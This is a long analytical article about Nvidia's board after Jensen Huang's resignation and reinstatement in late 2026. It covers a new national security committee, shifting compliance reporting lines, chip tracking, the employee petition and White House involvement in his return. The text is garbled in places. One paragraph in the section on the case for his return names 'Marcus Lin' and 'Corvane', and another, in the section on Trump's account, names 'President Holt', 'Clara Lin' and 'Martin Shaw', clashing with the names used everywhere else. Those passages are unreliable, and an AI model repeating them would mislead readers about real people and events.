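The committee meets at least once a quarter, both with management and in executive session, without management present. Two existing groups, the National Security Team and the Global Trade Compliance Team, now report directly to the committee. According to Nvidia's announcement, they were also to report to Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, on daily work.

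This direct line is the most valuable part of the arrangement. The directors could always ask about export controls, but their questions are of limited use if everyone who answers them works for the chief executive.

The directors also had a legal reason to act. Courts in Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, expect a board to make a good-faith effort to monitor the most important risks to its business. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. Export controls are about as important to Nvidia as food safety is to Blue Bell. A committee created in November 2026 does little to protect the directors from claims over sales made in 2024, but it would help them in a later case.

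### A hypothetical order

The following example is invented. A cloud company in Malaysia orders 30,000 GPUs for a new data center. An analyst on Nvidia's trade compliance team calculates that the chips will need about 50 megawatts, but the site can supply only 20. The customer may be planning to expand the site, or may intend to send most of the chips to China. Nvidia's sales staff want to book the order before the quarter ends. The customer's owner is a friend of Nvidia's chief executive.

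**Before 17 November.** Nvidia has not published its old reporting lines in detail, so this sequence is an informed guess. The analyst tells the head of the team, who asks the customer for an explanation and gets a vague one. Sales and compliance disagree, and the dispute goes to the general counsel, Timothy Teter. If the head of sales still objects, it goes to the chief executive, who has to decide on a friend's order. The directors hear about it only if one of these executives tells them or an employee makes a formal complaint.

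During the interval, the analyst and the head of the team do the same work as before, and Kress handles the dispute from day to day. But the head of the team can now also call Nora Johnson, whose committee can question the team without Kress in the room and ask an outside expert whether the customer's explanation makes sense. If Kress wants to ship the chips and the committee disagrees, the committee can take the matter to the full board, which can overrule her.

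After 23 November, Huang presumably takes over Kress's role, because she held it as interim chief executive. This again puts Huang, the customer's friend, in charge of the daily decision, though the team can still bypass him.

The arrangement's main weakness is that it relies on the compliance team choosing to alert the committee. Nvidia did not announce any rule requiring the team to report large or suspicious orders, or any power for the committee to hold back a shipment. Quarterly meetings are also too infrequent to catch smuggling quickly. Megaspeed bought an average of more than $2 billion of chips every three months, so a similar customer could receive a great many between two meetings. A simple fix would be to require the committee's approval for any order above a certain size that the compliance team has flagged.

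### The chief compliance officer

On 23 November, the day it reinstated Huang, Nvidia announced a search for its first chief compliance officer. The officer would oversee compliance across the whole company and report to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, not to the new committee.

The split makes sense because compliance covers far more than exports, including bribery, insider trading, conflicts of interest and the code of conduct. The committees also overlap. Going by the June assignments, two of the national security committee's three members also serve on the governance committee, Neal as its chair and Dabiri as a member, so an export problem reported to one committee was unlikely to stay hidden from the other.

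Nvidia changed that reporting line a week later, announcing on 30 November that the compliance chief would report to Huang and the board, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters article. A chief security officer and a vice president of global intelligence and national security would also report to Huang. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why all three would report to him.

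Nvidia presented all three roles as new, but Huang wrote in his testimony that he was "elevating our Chief Security Officer" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), so that post probably already existed at a lower level.

| Team or post | First announced line | Line in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trade Compliance Team | National security committee, and Kress for daily work | National security committee, and presumably Huang for daily work |
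| National Security Team | National security committee, and Kress for daily work | National security committee, and presumably Huang for daily work |
| Chief compliance officer | Governance committee | Huang and the board |
| Chief security officer | Huang | Huang |
| Vice president of global intelligence and national security | Huang | Huang |

Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that it was "perfectly normal" for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. He thought it mattered more which of them could hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. He is right, because a compliance chief whom Huang can fire on his own will hesitate to oppose him. Nvidia has not said who will have those powers.

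John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, was harsher. He expected the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive" and suspected that it might even give Huang more freedom by creating a false impression of monitoring. Nobody has started the job, so it is early to be that sure, but the change of 30 November supports his suspicion. Nvidia replaced a reporting line that excluded Huang with one that includes him twice. The governance committee consists only of independent directors, while Huang sits on the full board.

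The timing makes it harder to defend having Huang supervise the compliance chief. The compliance chief will help enforce the code of conduct, and Huang reportedly told employees on 24 November that he had violated parts of it. If a complaint concerns the chief executive, the compliance chief should be able to take it to the independent directors without telling him first. Nvidia could allow this and still let Huang supervise the compliance chief's ordinary work.

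The post of chief compliance officer was still vacant in early December. Nvidia had hired the search firm Russell Reynolds and was considering external candidates, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find its first chief compliance officer* (Constantin, 7 December 2026).

### Tracking the chips

Nvidia also announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must now use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying that a chip is genuine and where it is. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

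This could help the committee more than another executive would. In the hypothetical Malaysian order, Nvidia could check whether all 30,000 chips were running at the site. If 18,000 of them never reported a location, the compliance team would have evidence of a problem and could stop the next delivery.

The system is still small. It tracks more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed's $12 billion would have bought about 300,000 at roughly $40,000 each. The requirement is also aimed at companies that rent out chips, so a buyer who claims to need them for its own use may not be covered. Location data cannot stop a Chinese developer from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access address that problem, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide.

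### Can the committee check Huang?

GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026), published the day Huang returned, made a fair case for the committee. Nvidia now has a designated place to take questions about shipping to a particular customer, whoever the chief executive is. Before 17 November, it had no board committee dedicated to such questions.

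The committee can also get information without Huang's permission. He would find it much harder to approve a doubtful order if he knew that the compliance team could tell three directors about it the same day. If the directors concluded that he was ignoring the law, they could ask the full board to overrule or dismiss him.

It is less clear that the teams will use their line to the committee. Huang is running Nvidia again, and the company has not said whether he needs the committee's consent to replace the head of either team, cut its budget or change its duties. Warnings could also pass through two people who report to him before they reach Nora Johnson, because Huang told the Senate that the new vice president of global intelligence and the compliance chief would "help lead and work with" the export control team.

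Her committee could solve much of this with a few written rules. It could require its approval before either team head is appointed or dismissed, and require both heads to report within days any flagged order above a set value. It could also bar executives from decisions about customers they have a personal relationship with. Nvidia had announced no such rules by early December, and a person familiar with the board told Reuters on 30 November that the board was not planning sweeping changes "at this time".

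## The refusal to take Huang back and the campaign for his return

On 17 November 2026, the day Nvidia's board announced its national security committee, Jensen Huang publicly offered to return as chief executive. Harvey Jones, the board chair, turned him down a few hours later. By then a campaign for his reinstatement had been growing for days, with support from well-known executives and thousands of people who said they worked at Nvidia.

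### Huang's offer

Huang offered to return in a post on X, his first public statement since he resigned, according to *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored’ to return as CEO* (Gioino, 2026). *‘I own my mistakes’* (Constantin, 2026) covered the offer at 11:13 a.m. Eastern time, nearly six hours before Nvidia's results call.

Huang admitted to "serious mistakes in my personal life" and to falling short of the standards Nvidia expects of everyone. Hanson reported that he then wrote, referring to the campaign's calls for his return, that he would be "honored to answer these calls and return as CEO" if the board decided that this was best for "our shareholders, our employees, the company, and America". He presumably mentioned America to address people who saw him as a security risk.

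The post politely left the decision to the directors, but it also put pressure on them to accept or refuse in public. The Financial Times had already reported that Huang was discussing a return with people close to him, according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026), an AFP article. One ally told the newspaper he was gathering executives to seek the White House's support. Euronews called this effort a "war room" in its headline, *Jensen Huang allies build 'war room' to lobby Nvidia return, report* (2026). It is unclear how much of this Huang directed himself.

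### Jones's refusal

Nvidia published its results at about 4:20 p.m. and began its earnings call at 5 p.m. Before anyone discussed the figures, Jones told analysts that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He refused to answer questions about the resignation or the investigation and said only that the board would "communicate further when appropriate".

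The directors had probably made up their minds before Huang posted. Hanson noted that Newsweek had reported on Monday, citing Reuters, that the board was not considering his return. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026), Reuters called Jones's opening "a forceful response" to the campaign.

His words were less forceful than the headlines, and the difference mattered six days later. "Does not intend to" became "will not" both there and in Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. A board that truthfully states its present intention can change its mind later without having misled investors. Jones may have chosen the phrase for that reason, or he may just have been speaking the way company chairs usually do.

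Jones attributed Huang's resignation to a breach of the code of conduct but gave no separate reason for refusing to take him back. The breach could explain both decisions, since the behavior that led to Huang's resignation on 11 November was no more acceptable on 17 November. Jones implied a second reason when he said that the next chief executive would have to navigate national security issues "very carefully", which few listeners would have taken as a description of Huang.

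The search for a successor was also a practical reason to refuse. The board had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, and Jones wanted a permanent chief executive "as quickly as possible", but would wait for the right person. On Kalshi, where people bet on future events, the favorite was Rene Haas, the head of the chip company Arm and a former Nvidia executive, at 25 percent. Someone like Haas would take a risk by talking to Nvidia while running another company, and would have little reason to do so if Huang might return. A firm refusal made the search more credible. Kalshi's traders seem to have believed the refusal, since they gave Huang only a 9 percent chance.

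### What the board left unexplained

Jones did not tell investors whether the directors would reconsider if Joon H. Kim's investigation cleared Huang of any security lapse, or whether the code of conduct had already settled the matter. Knowing this would have helped investors, candidates for the job and Huang.

The board also did not explain why Huang had to leave before the investigation had properly started. Many employees had expected the findings to come before any departure, according to Wired's reporting in Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026). The directors have not said whether they considered suspending him instead.

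The board had some good reasons to keep quiet. A fuller account of Huang's conduct could have identified employees who had done nothing to become public figures, and it could have let witnesses learn what others had already said. Neither reason applied to whether the refusal was final, which Jones could have stated in one sentence.

### The petition

The campaign began inside Nvidia before Huang resigned. A longtime engineer posted in the company's internal suggestion box, urging the board to share its findings, formally ask staff whether Huang should continue, and consider employees' opinions before acting. By 13 November the post had more than 1,600 comments. One employee emailed the whole company demanding an explanation of Huang's exit, and about two dozen others supported him on LinkedIn in the hours after the announcement.

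Another Nvidia employee then built a website, Stand With Jensen, where anyone could sign an open letter to the board. Winkler (2026) reported in *The Campaign to Bring Back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* that the site nearly failed under the traffic. The employee had built it with Replit, a service for building software, and on Friday 13 November somebody texted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, for help. Masad found that the site could accept only 200 signatures a minute, far fewer than were arriving. He removed the limit and added a captcha to keep out automated programs.

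The open letter seeking Huang's return had more than 43,000 signatures when Fathima Zahra H (2026) wrote about it in *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*. It had more than 115,000 by Saturday afternoon, according to Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026), and more than 179,000 on Monday morning, according to Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026).

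These are the website's own numbers, and nobody outside the campaign has checked them. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) warned that the signatures could not be verified. Winkler reported that several people, including prominent Nvidia employees, had found their names on the list though they had not signed. Masad added the captcha only after the site was busy, so programs may have submitted some of the early names. Even so, the true count would be small only if a very large share of the 179,000 signatures were fraudulent.

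The employee count matters more to the board but is less certain. AFP reported on 15 November that more than 7,500 signers called themselves Nvidia employees, equivalent to 18 percent of the workforce. A day later, Reuters put the figure at more than 8,400 and CBS News at more than 8,800. EconoTimes' *Campaign Calls for Jensen Huang’s Return as Nvidia CEO After Resignation* (2026) compared the two later counts and noted that signers reported their own employers, which the campaign did not verify. AFP's percentage implies a workforce of about 42,000, so the highest count would be roughly a fifth of it.

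### Executives and shareholders

Besides Masad, the confirmed signatories Winkler listed included the Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, the investor Gavin Baker, Shopify's chief executive Tobias Lütke and Tim Sweeney, who runs the video game company Epic Games. AFP also named Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* added Steve Chen, a former technology chief of YouTube. Elon Musk wrote on X on 13 November that he intended to sign a petition, and according to Hanson, he later said he had.

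Several of these people had business reasons to want Huang back. Musk's xAI builds on Nvidia hardware, and many startups hope for an investment from Nvidia. They may still have been sincere, and people who deal with a chief executive often know best how good he is. But customers may judge Nvidia's chief executive partly by how generous he is to them.

Baker, who runs investments at Atreides Management, also wrote to the board on 13 November with Brad Gerstner, the head of Altimeter Capital. AFP described them as major shareholders. Their letter was more cautious than the petition. They urged the directors to search carefully and keep "all options" open, including Huang's return.

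The two investors' letter was probably harder for the board to ignore than the petition. Most of the 179,000 signers had no formal power over Nvidia's directors, but shareholders would vote on the board again at the next annual meeting. They had supported Huang at the last meeting, so a director who kept him out for good could expect some opposition. Two investors were too few to amount to a shareholder revolt, however, and Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst who had long been optimistic about Nvidia, saw "no chance" of a comeback despite the pressure.

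### The case for his return

The campaign, whose slogan was "due process, not mob justice", asked the board in the open letter to "bring Jensen back while an independent investigation establishes the facts". It also wanted the directors to hear Huang's side and publish their reasoning.

This argument is strongest on the spying allegations. Nobody had shown publicly that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, and it would be unfair to end someone's career because a foreign service had targeted them. The argument is much weaker on the code of conduct, because Huang had admitted to falling short of Nvidia's standards. Due process also does not normally mean keeping full authority during an inquiry, and an employer who wants to be fair to both the accused and the witnesses usually puts the accused on paid leave. The campaign asked for Huang to be reinstated, though it could have asked for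 leave instead and still defended the principle in its slogan.

Its second argument was that Nvidia needed him. One employee told Wired that "Nvidia is Nvidia because of Jensen" and worried that the company would eventually suffer without him. Analysts told Reuters that Huang had controlled the plan for future chips, the largest customer deals and relations with Washington. Amazon's executive chair, Jeff Bezos, said at a conference on 17 November that he would not hire an outsider if Nvidia didn't bring Huang back, because the company was too complicated. Anshel Sag of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy disagreed that Nvidia needed Huang in the near term, since his executives had been carrying out his plans for years.

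Some supporters also argued that the AI industry needed Huang. Under Huang, Nvidia had financed so many startups and data centers that people called it "the central bank of AI". A successor might be less willing to lend and invest, and Colette Kress's review of such deals gave young cloud companies reason to worry.

This is a good argument for the industry but a doubtful one for Nvidia's board, whose fiduciary duty is to the company and its shareholders. If the financing is profitable, the directors should want to continue it under any chief executive. If it mostly helps customers buy chips they could not otherwise afford, as critics of these circular deals suspect, shareholders might be better off with a stricter chief executive.

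Kalanick, who lost his own post at Uber in 2017 under pressure from investors, made the argument about private life most directly. He wrote that Huang had erred but had done nothing that "rises to the bar of separating him from his company". An anonymous commenter on the suggestion-box post similarly wrote that everyone makes mistakes and that Huang deserved a second chance.

Marcus Lin's supporters argued that an unfaithful husband could still run a chip company well. That defense depended on his conduct being private, but by 17 November the reported relationships involved two Corvane employees and the former head of a company that had bought billions of dollars of Corvane's chips. His supporters therefore needed to show that he had kept his personal interests out of his decisions, and nobody yet knew whether he had.

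### The case against

The governance expert Charles Elson told Newsweek, "No one is above company policy, even the CEO." The petition for Huang's return drew 179,000 signatures, support that a middle manager who had a relationship with a subordinate could not expect.

Under Elson's principle, Huang should receive the same punishment as anyone else who had done the same thing, but that need not be dismissal, since Nvidia's code allows milder measures. Nvidia has not published how it treats other managers in such cases. If it usually moves one of the two people to another team and issues a warning, the principle could even support Huang's return. Reassignment is harder when a chief executive is involved, though, because every team ultimately reports to him.

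The unfinished investigation was a stronger reason to refuse, as Kim had been at work for only about a week. If the board waited and Kim cleared Huang, Nvidia would have lost some months of his leadership, but he would still have been available unless it had hired a successor. Bringing him back first looks much riskier, because the board would have had to remove him again if Kim found serious misconduct, after telling everyone that he was fit to lead. Supporters could answer that the company might appoint a new chief executive before Kim finished, which would make waiting the same as refusing. The board could have met that objection by promising not to fill the post until the investigation ended.

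Opponents of Huang's return could object on national security grounds without proving that he had done anything wrong. US intelligence agencies were still trying to establish how close Alice Huang was to the Ministry of State Security and what information she might have passed on, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Nvidia's chief executive sees the company's most sensitive plans and negotiates with the government over what it can sell to China. A board can decide not to have someone in that position while such questions remain unanswered, just as an agency can suspend a security clearance before anyone has proved a leak. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and wanted an outsider as chief executive.

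The remaining objection concerned Huang's colleagues. The executives and investors who praised him mostly dealt with him as a customer, a partner or an equal, so they were poorly placed to judge how he treated his employees. Reported relationships with employees raise that question even if everyone consented, because colleagues may wonder whether a promotion was fair and may not feel free to complain. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted that not all of Nvidia's staff supported his return. On the results call, Kress acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees. Neither statement indicates how many critics there were.

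### Opinion inside Nvidia

AP's *Campaign to reinstate Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang gains momentum* (2026) reported that many Nvidia employees supported the campaign. This is very likely true, since even half of the 8,400 self-described employees in Reuters' count would be many. It is much harder to tell whether most employees did.

Suppose that Nvidia has 42,000 employees and that all 8,400 signatures are genuine. The petition would have that many employee signatures if 60 percent of the staff wanted Huang back and a third of them signed, or if only 30 percent wanted him back and two thirds of them signed. Nobody knows how likely a supporter was to sign, so the count doesn't show whether most employees wanted him back.

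Outsiders can learn even less from the suggestion-box post about how many employees supported Huang's return. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*, wrote that many of the comments called for his return, but Wired, whose report Lilly was summarizing, mentioned only "several" that asked the board to find a way to bring Huang back. The engineer had written the post before the resignation to ask for a consultation, and one person can comment many times.

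Wired also looked for LinkedIn posts by Nvidia employees who supported the resignation and found none. One would expect roughly this result even if a large minority of employees had been glad to see Huang go. An employee who praised him publicly risked little if he stayed away and might be remembered kindly if he returned, while a critic who used their own name would have had a serious problem if he came back. Critics also had less reason to organize, because the board had already done what they wanted. Anyone who knew something about Huang's conduct could tell Kim's team instead of posting on LinkedIn.

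Some employees may also have signed because they owned Nvidia shares and expected Huang's return to raise the price, whatever they thought of him as a boss.

Reuters raised the comparison with OpenAI, where a much larger share of employees backed the chief executive's return. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. So few employees had not signed that their views hardly mattered, and the directors faced losing most of the staff. Nvidia's campaign had the support of perhaps a fifth of the staff, and its open letter appealed to the board without a comparable mass threat to resign.

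Huang probably had wide support at Nvidia, where he had made many employees rich. But the directors needed to know how many people would leave if he stayed away, and how many would feel unable to work for him if he returned. They could have learned much more about both from an anonymous survey than they did from the petition. The engineer who wrote the suggestion-box post had asked for something similar before Huang resigned.

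## The decision to reinstate Huang

Nvidia's board reportedly voted late on Sunday 22 November 2026 to reinstate Jensen Huang, and the company announced the decision on Monday morning. Five days before the vote, the board's chair, Harvey Jones, had told investors that the board did not intend to take Huang back. During those five days, President Donald Trump returned from China, decided he wanted Huang back and sent Vice President JD Vance to arrange it.

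### The weekend

Most of what is known about the weekend comes from Trump, who talked about it freely, and from unnamed sources who spoke to The New York Times, the Financial Times and the news site Semafor. Stanciuc collected much of this reporting in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (2026) and *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* (2026). Times in the table are Eastern.

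| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About Friday 20 November | Trump returns from China and decides to help Huang | Unnamed sources (New York Times) |
| 21–22 November | Vance talks privately with Huang and works with the board | Unnamed sources (New York Times); Trump later praised Vance on the record |
| Date unclear | Trump consults the attorney general and the intelligence chief | Trump, on the record |
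| Sunday 22 November | Trump posts that he hopes the board will rehire Huang | Public post |
| Sunday | Trump joins a board meeting by phone | Unnamed sources (Semafor); Trump confirms speaking to the board, but not this call |
| Sunday night | Trump speaks with Huang | Trump, on the record |
| Late Sunday | The board votes unanimously for Huang | Nvidia confirmed the unanimous vote; the time comes from an unnamed source (Semafor) |
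| Monday 23 November, by 9:17 a.m. | Nvidia announces the reinstatement | Company statement |
| Monday, by 10:30 a.m. | Trump tells CNBC that he convinced the board | Trump, on the record |

On 12 November, Trump wanted Tim Cook of Apple to run Nvidia. Four days later, he "would not mind" having Huang back and thought Huang had "learned a big lesson", according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*. The Times reported that he decided in Huang's favour late that week "despite concerns from his own national security agencies", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026).

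According to the Times, Vance was trying to get the board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Vance could only pass on what others had concluded, since a vice president does not run prosecutions or write intelligence assessments. Trump told the newspaper that he had gone to Attorney General Todd Blanche and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, before recommending Huang, because he did not want to back Huang and then "all of a sudden have somebody get indicted".

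The Financial Times reported that Huang's allies had been lobbying since the day he resigned. One of them set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance, which was probably the private conversation the Times described. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, had no part in the talks. Leaving her out was reasonable, since she was not a director and would lose the top job if the talks succeeded. But Vance may have known more than she did about who would run Nvidia on Monday.

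### Where the accounts conflict

Semafor reported that Trump dialed into the board's meeting to argue for Huang. Stanciuc attributed this to people familiar with the matter, but Mollman, in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, attributed it to one person, so the claim may rest on a single source. Tangermann, in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (2026), described the call as a scolding, which goes further than the other two summaries of the same report.

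The White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved", but that does not establish whether he dialed in to the board meeting. Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". He did not say whether he had dialed in himself, only that he was "represented" at the meeting, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*. He would not say who represented him. He probably talked to at least some directors that weekend, since both he and Semafor's sources say so.

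It is also unclear who first raised the assurance. Trump said the directors "did ask for" it. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes administration officials strategizing over a weekend and offering the company assurances. Nvidia wrote that the board "received input", which fits either account. The conversation was due diligence if the board asked the government about a candidate, but it looks more like lobbying if the government came to the board first with a candidate it already favored.

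The third conflict concerns the timing of Trump's posts on Truth Social. Gioino reported that Trump posted his hope for Huang's return hours before the board met. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, quoted a post that called the return the "correct and proper decision" and claimed that the government had "no reason to believe" it posed "any risk" to national security. Nolan treated this post as a reaction to the announcement, but Gioino seems to place one of its sentences among Trump's remarks of the preceding days.

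If Trump published his security verdict before the vote, a director who voted against reinstating Huang would have been publicly contradicting the president on national security without access to the evidence.

### The board's two grounds

In its announcement, Nvidia said the board reinstated Huang because it was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead" after "a series of discussions and meetings" with him, and because it was confident, based on the government's input, that his return posed "no national security risk".

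Candor is a strange reason to reinstate someone who resigned over his conduct, because a person can be completely honest about having done something that disqualifies him. On 17 November, Jones attributed the resignation to behavior inconsistent with the code of conduct. The announcement of 23 November does not mention the code. The directors may have decided that the breach was less serious than they first thought, or that Huang had been punished enough, but they did not tell shareholders either of these things.

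Huang's candor would make more sense as a reason to reinstate him if the directors had originally lost patience with him because he had not told them everything, as Wired's sources suggested. Full answers from him would then have resolved their complaint. This is the most charitable reading of the announcement, and it may well be correct.

The directors still needed a way to check Huang's answers, which was the job of Joon H. Kim, the lawyer running the board's investigation. They could have asked Kim for an interim report on whether Huang's account matched the records so far, but Nvidia has not said that they did.

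Much was still unresolved when the board declared itself satisfied. Eight days later, on 1 December, Huang told House investigators under oath that his two main contacts in the administration were Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that he could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either man, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. Those messages could matter a good deal to an investigator because Lutnick's department licenses Nvidia's exports. Huang may have forgotten, though, and people delete messages for ordinary reasons.

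The second ground is harder to examine because Nvidia published so little about it. Mollman pointed out that the statement did not name the officials or describe the information behind their assurance. Nvidia also has not said whether the directors got anything in writing. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration to tell Congress what the "input" was and who gave it.

### Trump's account of the assurance

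Trump described the administration's assurance in more modest terms than Nvidia did. In an interview with Eamon Javers of CNBC, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he said the administration had given the board its assurance "at least with everything we know", and he repeated the qualification a moment later. He wrote in his post that the government had "no reason to believe" there was a risk, a line that CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them" to reinstate Jensen Huang* also quoted.

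Both statements are about what the government knew, but Nvidia's is about Huang. In its press release, Nvidia took the lack of known evidence to mean that there was no risk. It made the strongest claim despite having the least access to the intelligence. The board could have written instead that senior officials had told it they knew of no security objection.

Reporter Paul Decker asked about a report that Clara Lin had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security during her affair with chief executive Martin Shaw. President Holt did not dispute it. "Well, who isn't in contact?" he replied, adding that he had just met China's president himself. The comparison fails because Holt knew whom he was meeting, while the worry about Shaw was that he might have confided in someone without knowing who else was listening.

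Trump then gave what seems to have been his real argument, that losing Huang's "brain power" would be "a far bigger threat than anything we're talking about". He was accepting one risk to avoid a larger one. That is a respectable way to reason about a chief executive, and he may be right about which risk is larger, but his claim differs from Nvidia's, which was that there was nothing to weigh.

### His motives

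Officials told CBS News that Trump had acted out of economic concerns. Asked whether the sell-off in technology shares had influenced him, Trump answered, "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more, because Huang had "other chips in his brain that nobody else knows about". He also talked repeatedly about protecting geniuses, and cited Xi's opinion that Huang was brilliant, even though the case concerned Chinese espionage.

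He also had a financial interest. Nvidia was one of his three largest individual stock holdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, Gioino reported. If his stake was still in that range before the announcement, a rise of a third would have added roughly $4 million to $19 million. His latest disclosure also showed purchases of up to $380,000 in Nvidia shares a few weeks before the scandal. The White House says that outside advisers run his investments without his direction, and the disclosures contain no evidence to the contrary.

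Even if the money did not influence Trump, it was a problem for Nvidia's directors because they were relying on the word of someone who stood to gain financially from an outcome he also wanted for political reasons. An assurance from a career official with no stake in the answer would have been more reliable, though the Times's report of concerns inside the security agencies suggests that such an official might have been less reassuring.

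### What such an assurance could establish

Kim could not see the secret evidence about Alice Huang. Only the government could tell the board whether it had found signs that Jensen Huang passed on secrets, so the board was sensible to ask. It would have deserved much harsher criticism if it had reinstated him without asking.

At most, the answer could establish that the agencies had not yet found damaging evidence against Huang and that prosecutors had no present plan to charge him. The Justice Department had confirmed its criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the data center company that Alice Huang once ran, only a week earlier, and intelligence agencies were reportedly still looking into her ties to China. Evidence from a seized phone or a cooperative witness could change either of these.

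Trump told CNBC that his officials had done "a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang was "exonerated", before adding, "I don't know what word you want to use." The absence of charges in an open case does not exonerate everyone involved. Trump seemed to partly recognize this, because he went on to say "Who knows" about whether buyers who resell Nvidia's chips might cause a problem in the future.

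Two days after the announcement, *‘I made some terrible mistakes’: Huang apologises to Nvidia staff* (Dina, 2026) reported that Trump had called a pardon an option. This makes the assurance about criminal charges more reliable as a prediction, because a president who is willing to pardon Huang can keep him out of federal court whatever investigators find. It also makes the assurance weaker evidence that Huang did nothing wrong, since the prediction would hold even if he had.

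A pardon would apply only to federal crimes, so it would not stop a case under California law or end the SEC's civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures. It would also not show whether Huang had favored a customer or a subordinate because of a relationship, which the board, as his employer, most needed to know.

The directors probably have more legal protection than this reasoning justifies. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts generally do not second-guess a decision by directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided the company chose that expert with reasonable care. Nobody at Nvidia chose Blanche, Clayton or Vance, so this second protection fits the case badly. A shareholder who sued would probably focus on whether the board was properly informed,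 since it voted before its own investigator had reported.

### What had changed since 17 November

By Sunday, the code of conduct had not changed since Jones ruled Huang out on Tuesday, and Huang's breach of it was no less serious. Kim's work was still unfinished. The outside inquiries had grown, with reports that the SEC was looking at accounting as well as disclosure.

The main change was that keeping Huang out had become more expensive. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply during the week, pulling down much of the technology sector. Trump said this had made the directors "a lot easier to convince" than they would have been a week and a half earlier. He was probably not describing an earlier attempt of his own, because he was still recommending Cook then.

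The directors who opposed Huang had also lost a candidate. Rene Haas, the head of the chip company Arm and the favorite in betting markets, had signed a new contract there, according to Stanciuc. Other people could have done the job, but the board would have needed to name an alternative to defend an unpopular refusal to reinstate Huang, and it had none five days after the earnings call.

The board may not have been as firm on 17 November as Jones sounded. Semafor reported that day that a faction of directors was pushing to bring Huang back. Jones had told analysts that the vote to accept Huang's resignation was unanimous, but he did not say the same about the refusal to reinstate him. If several of the ten directors already wanted Huang back, Trump and Vance had to persuade only the rest, and the last few may have made the vote unanimous just to avoid a public split.

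The directors' only new information on the security question was the government's assurance, but they also had several new reasons to want the answer to be yes. Those reasons created a danger that they would accept on 22 November the same assurance they would have found too weak on 17 November.

Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do," as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). Huang dismissed the idea that the board had taken him back under pressure from Trump, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Each had an interest in his version, since Trump wanted the credit and Huang needed his employees to believe that the directors had chosen him freely.

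Nvidia's wording is closer to Trump's version. The board wrote that its confidence on national security was "based on" the government's input. Without that input, it would have had to wait for Kim or reinstate Huang with the security question open, which it had been unwilling to do a few days before. The falling share price might have forced the same decision by Christmas, but the board probably could not have made it that Sunday without the White House.

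### Waiting, or taking him back on conditions

The board had good practical reasons to wait, since Nvidia was running well under Kress and its next results were about three months away. Kim might have needed weeks or months, but in the meantime the board could have promised to consider reinstating Huang if the investigation cleared him. That would have given investors some hope and Huang a strong reason to cooperate.

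But waiting would have meant refusing a president whose government decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China and was taking a cut of those sales. Trump praised the directors for giving way and said that if another board had fought him "it would have been a disaster, in my opinion". He may have been thinking only of the share price, but a director could also have heard a warning. Avoiding a fight with Washington is a legitimate business reason, and fiduciary duty may even require directors to consider it. If it influenced the board, Nvidia should have included it among the reasons it gave shareholders.

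The board could also have restored Huang only in part, as OpenAI did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned as chief executive without his board seat while an outside law firm reviewed the events around his dismissal. He became a director again in March 2024, after the review had ended. Nvidia could have done almost exactly the same, and the arrangement would not have been new to the company, since Kress had just run it for eleven days without being a director.

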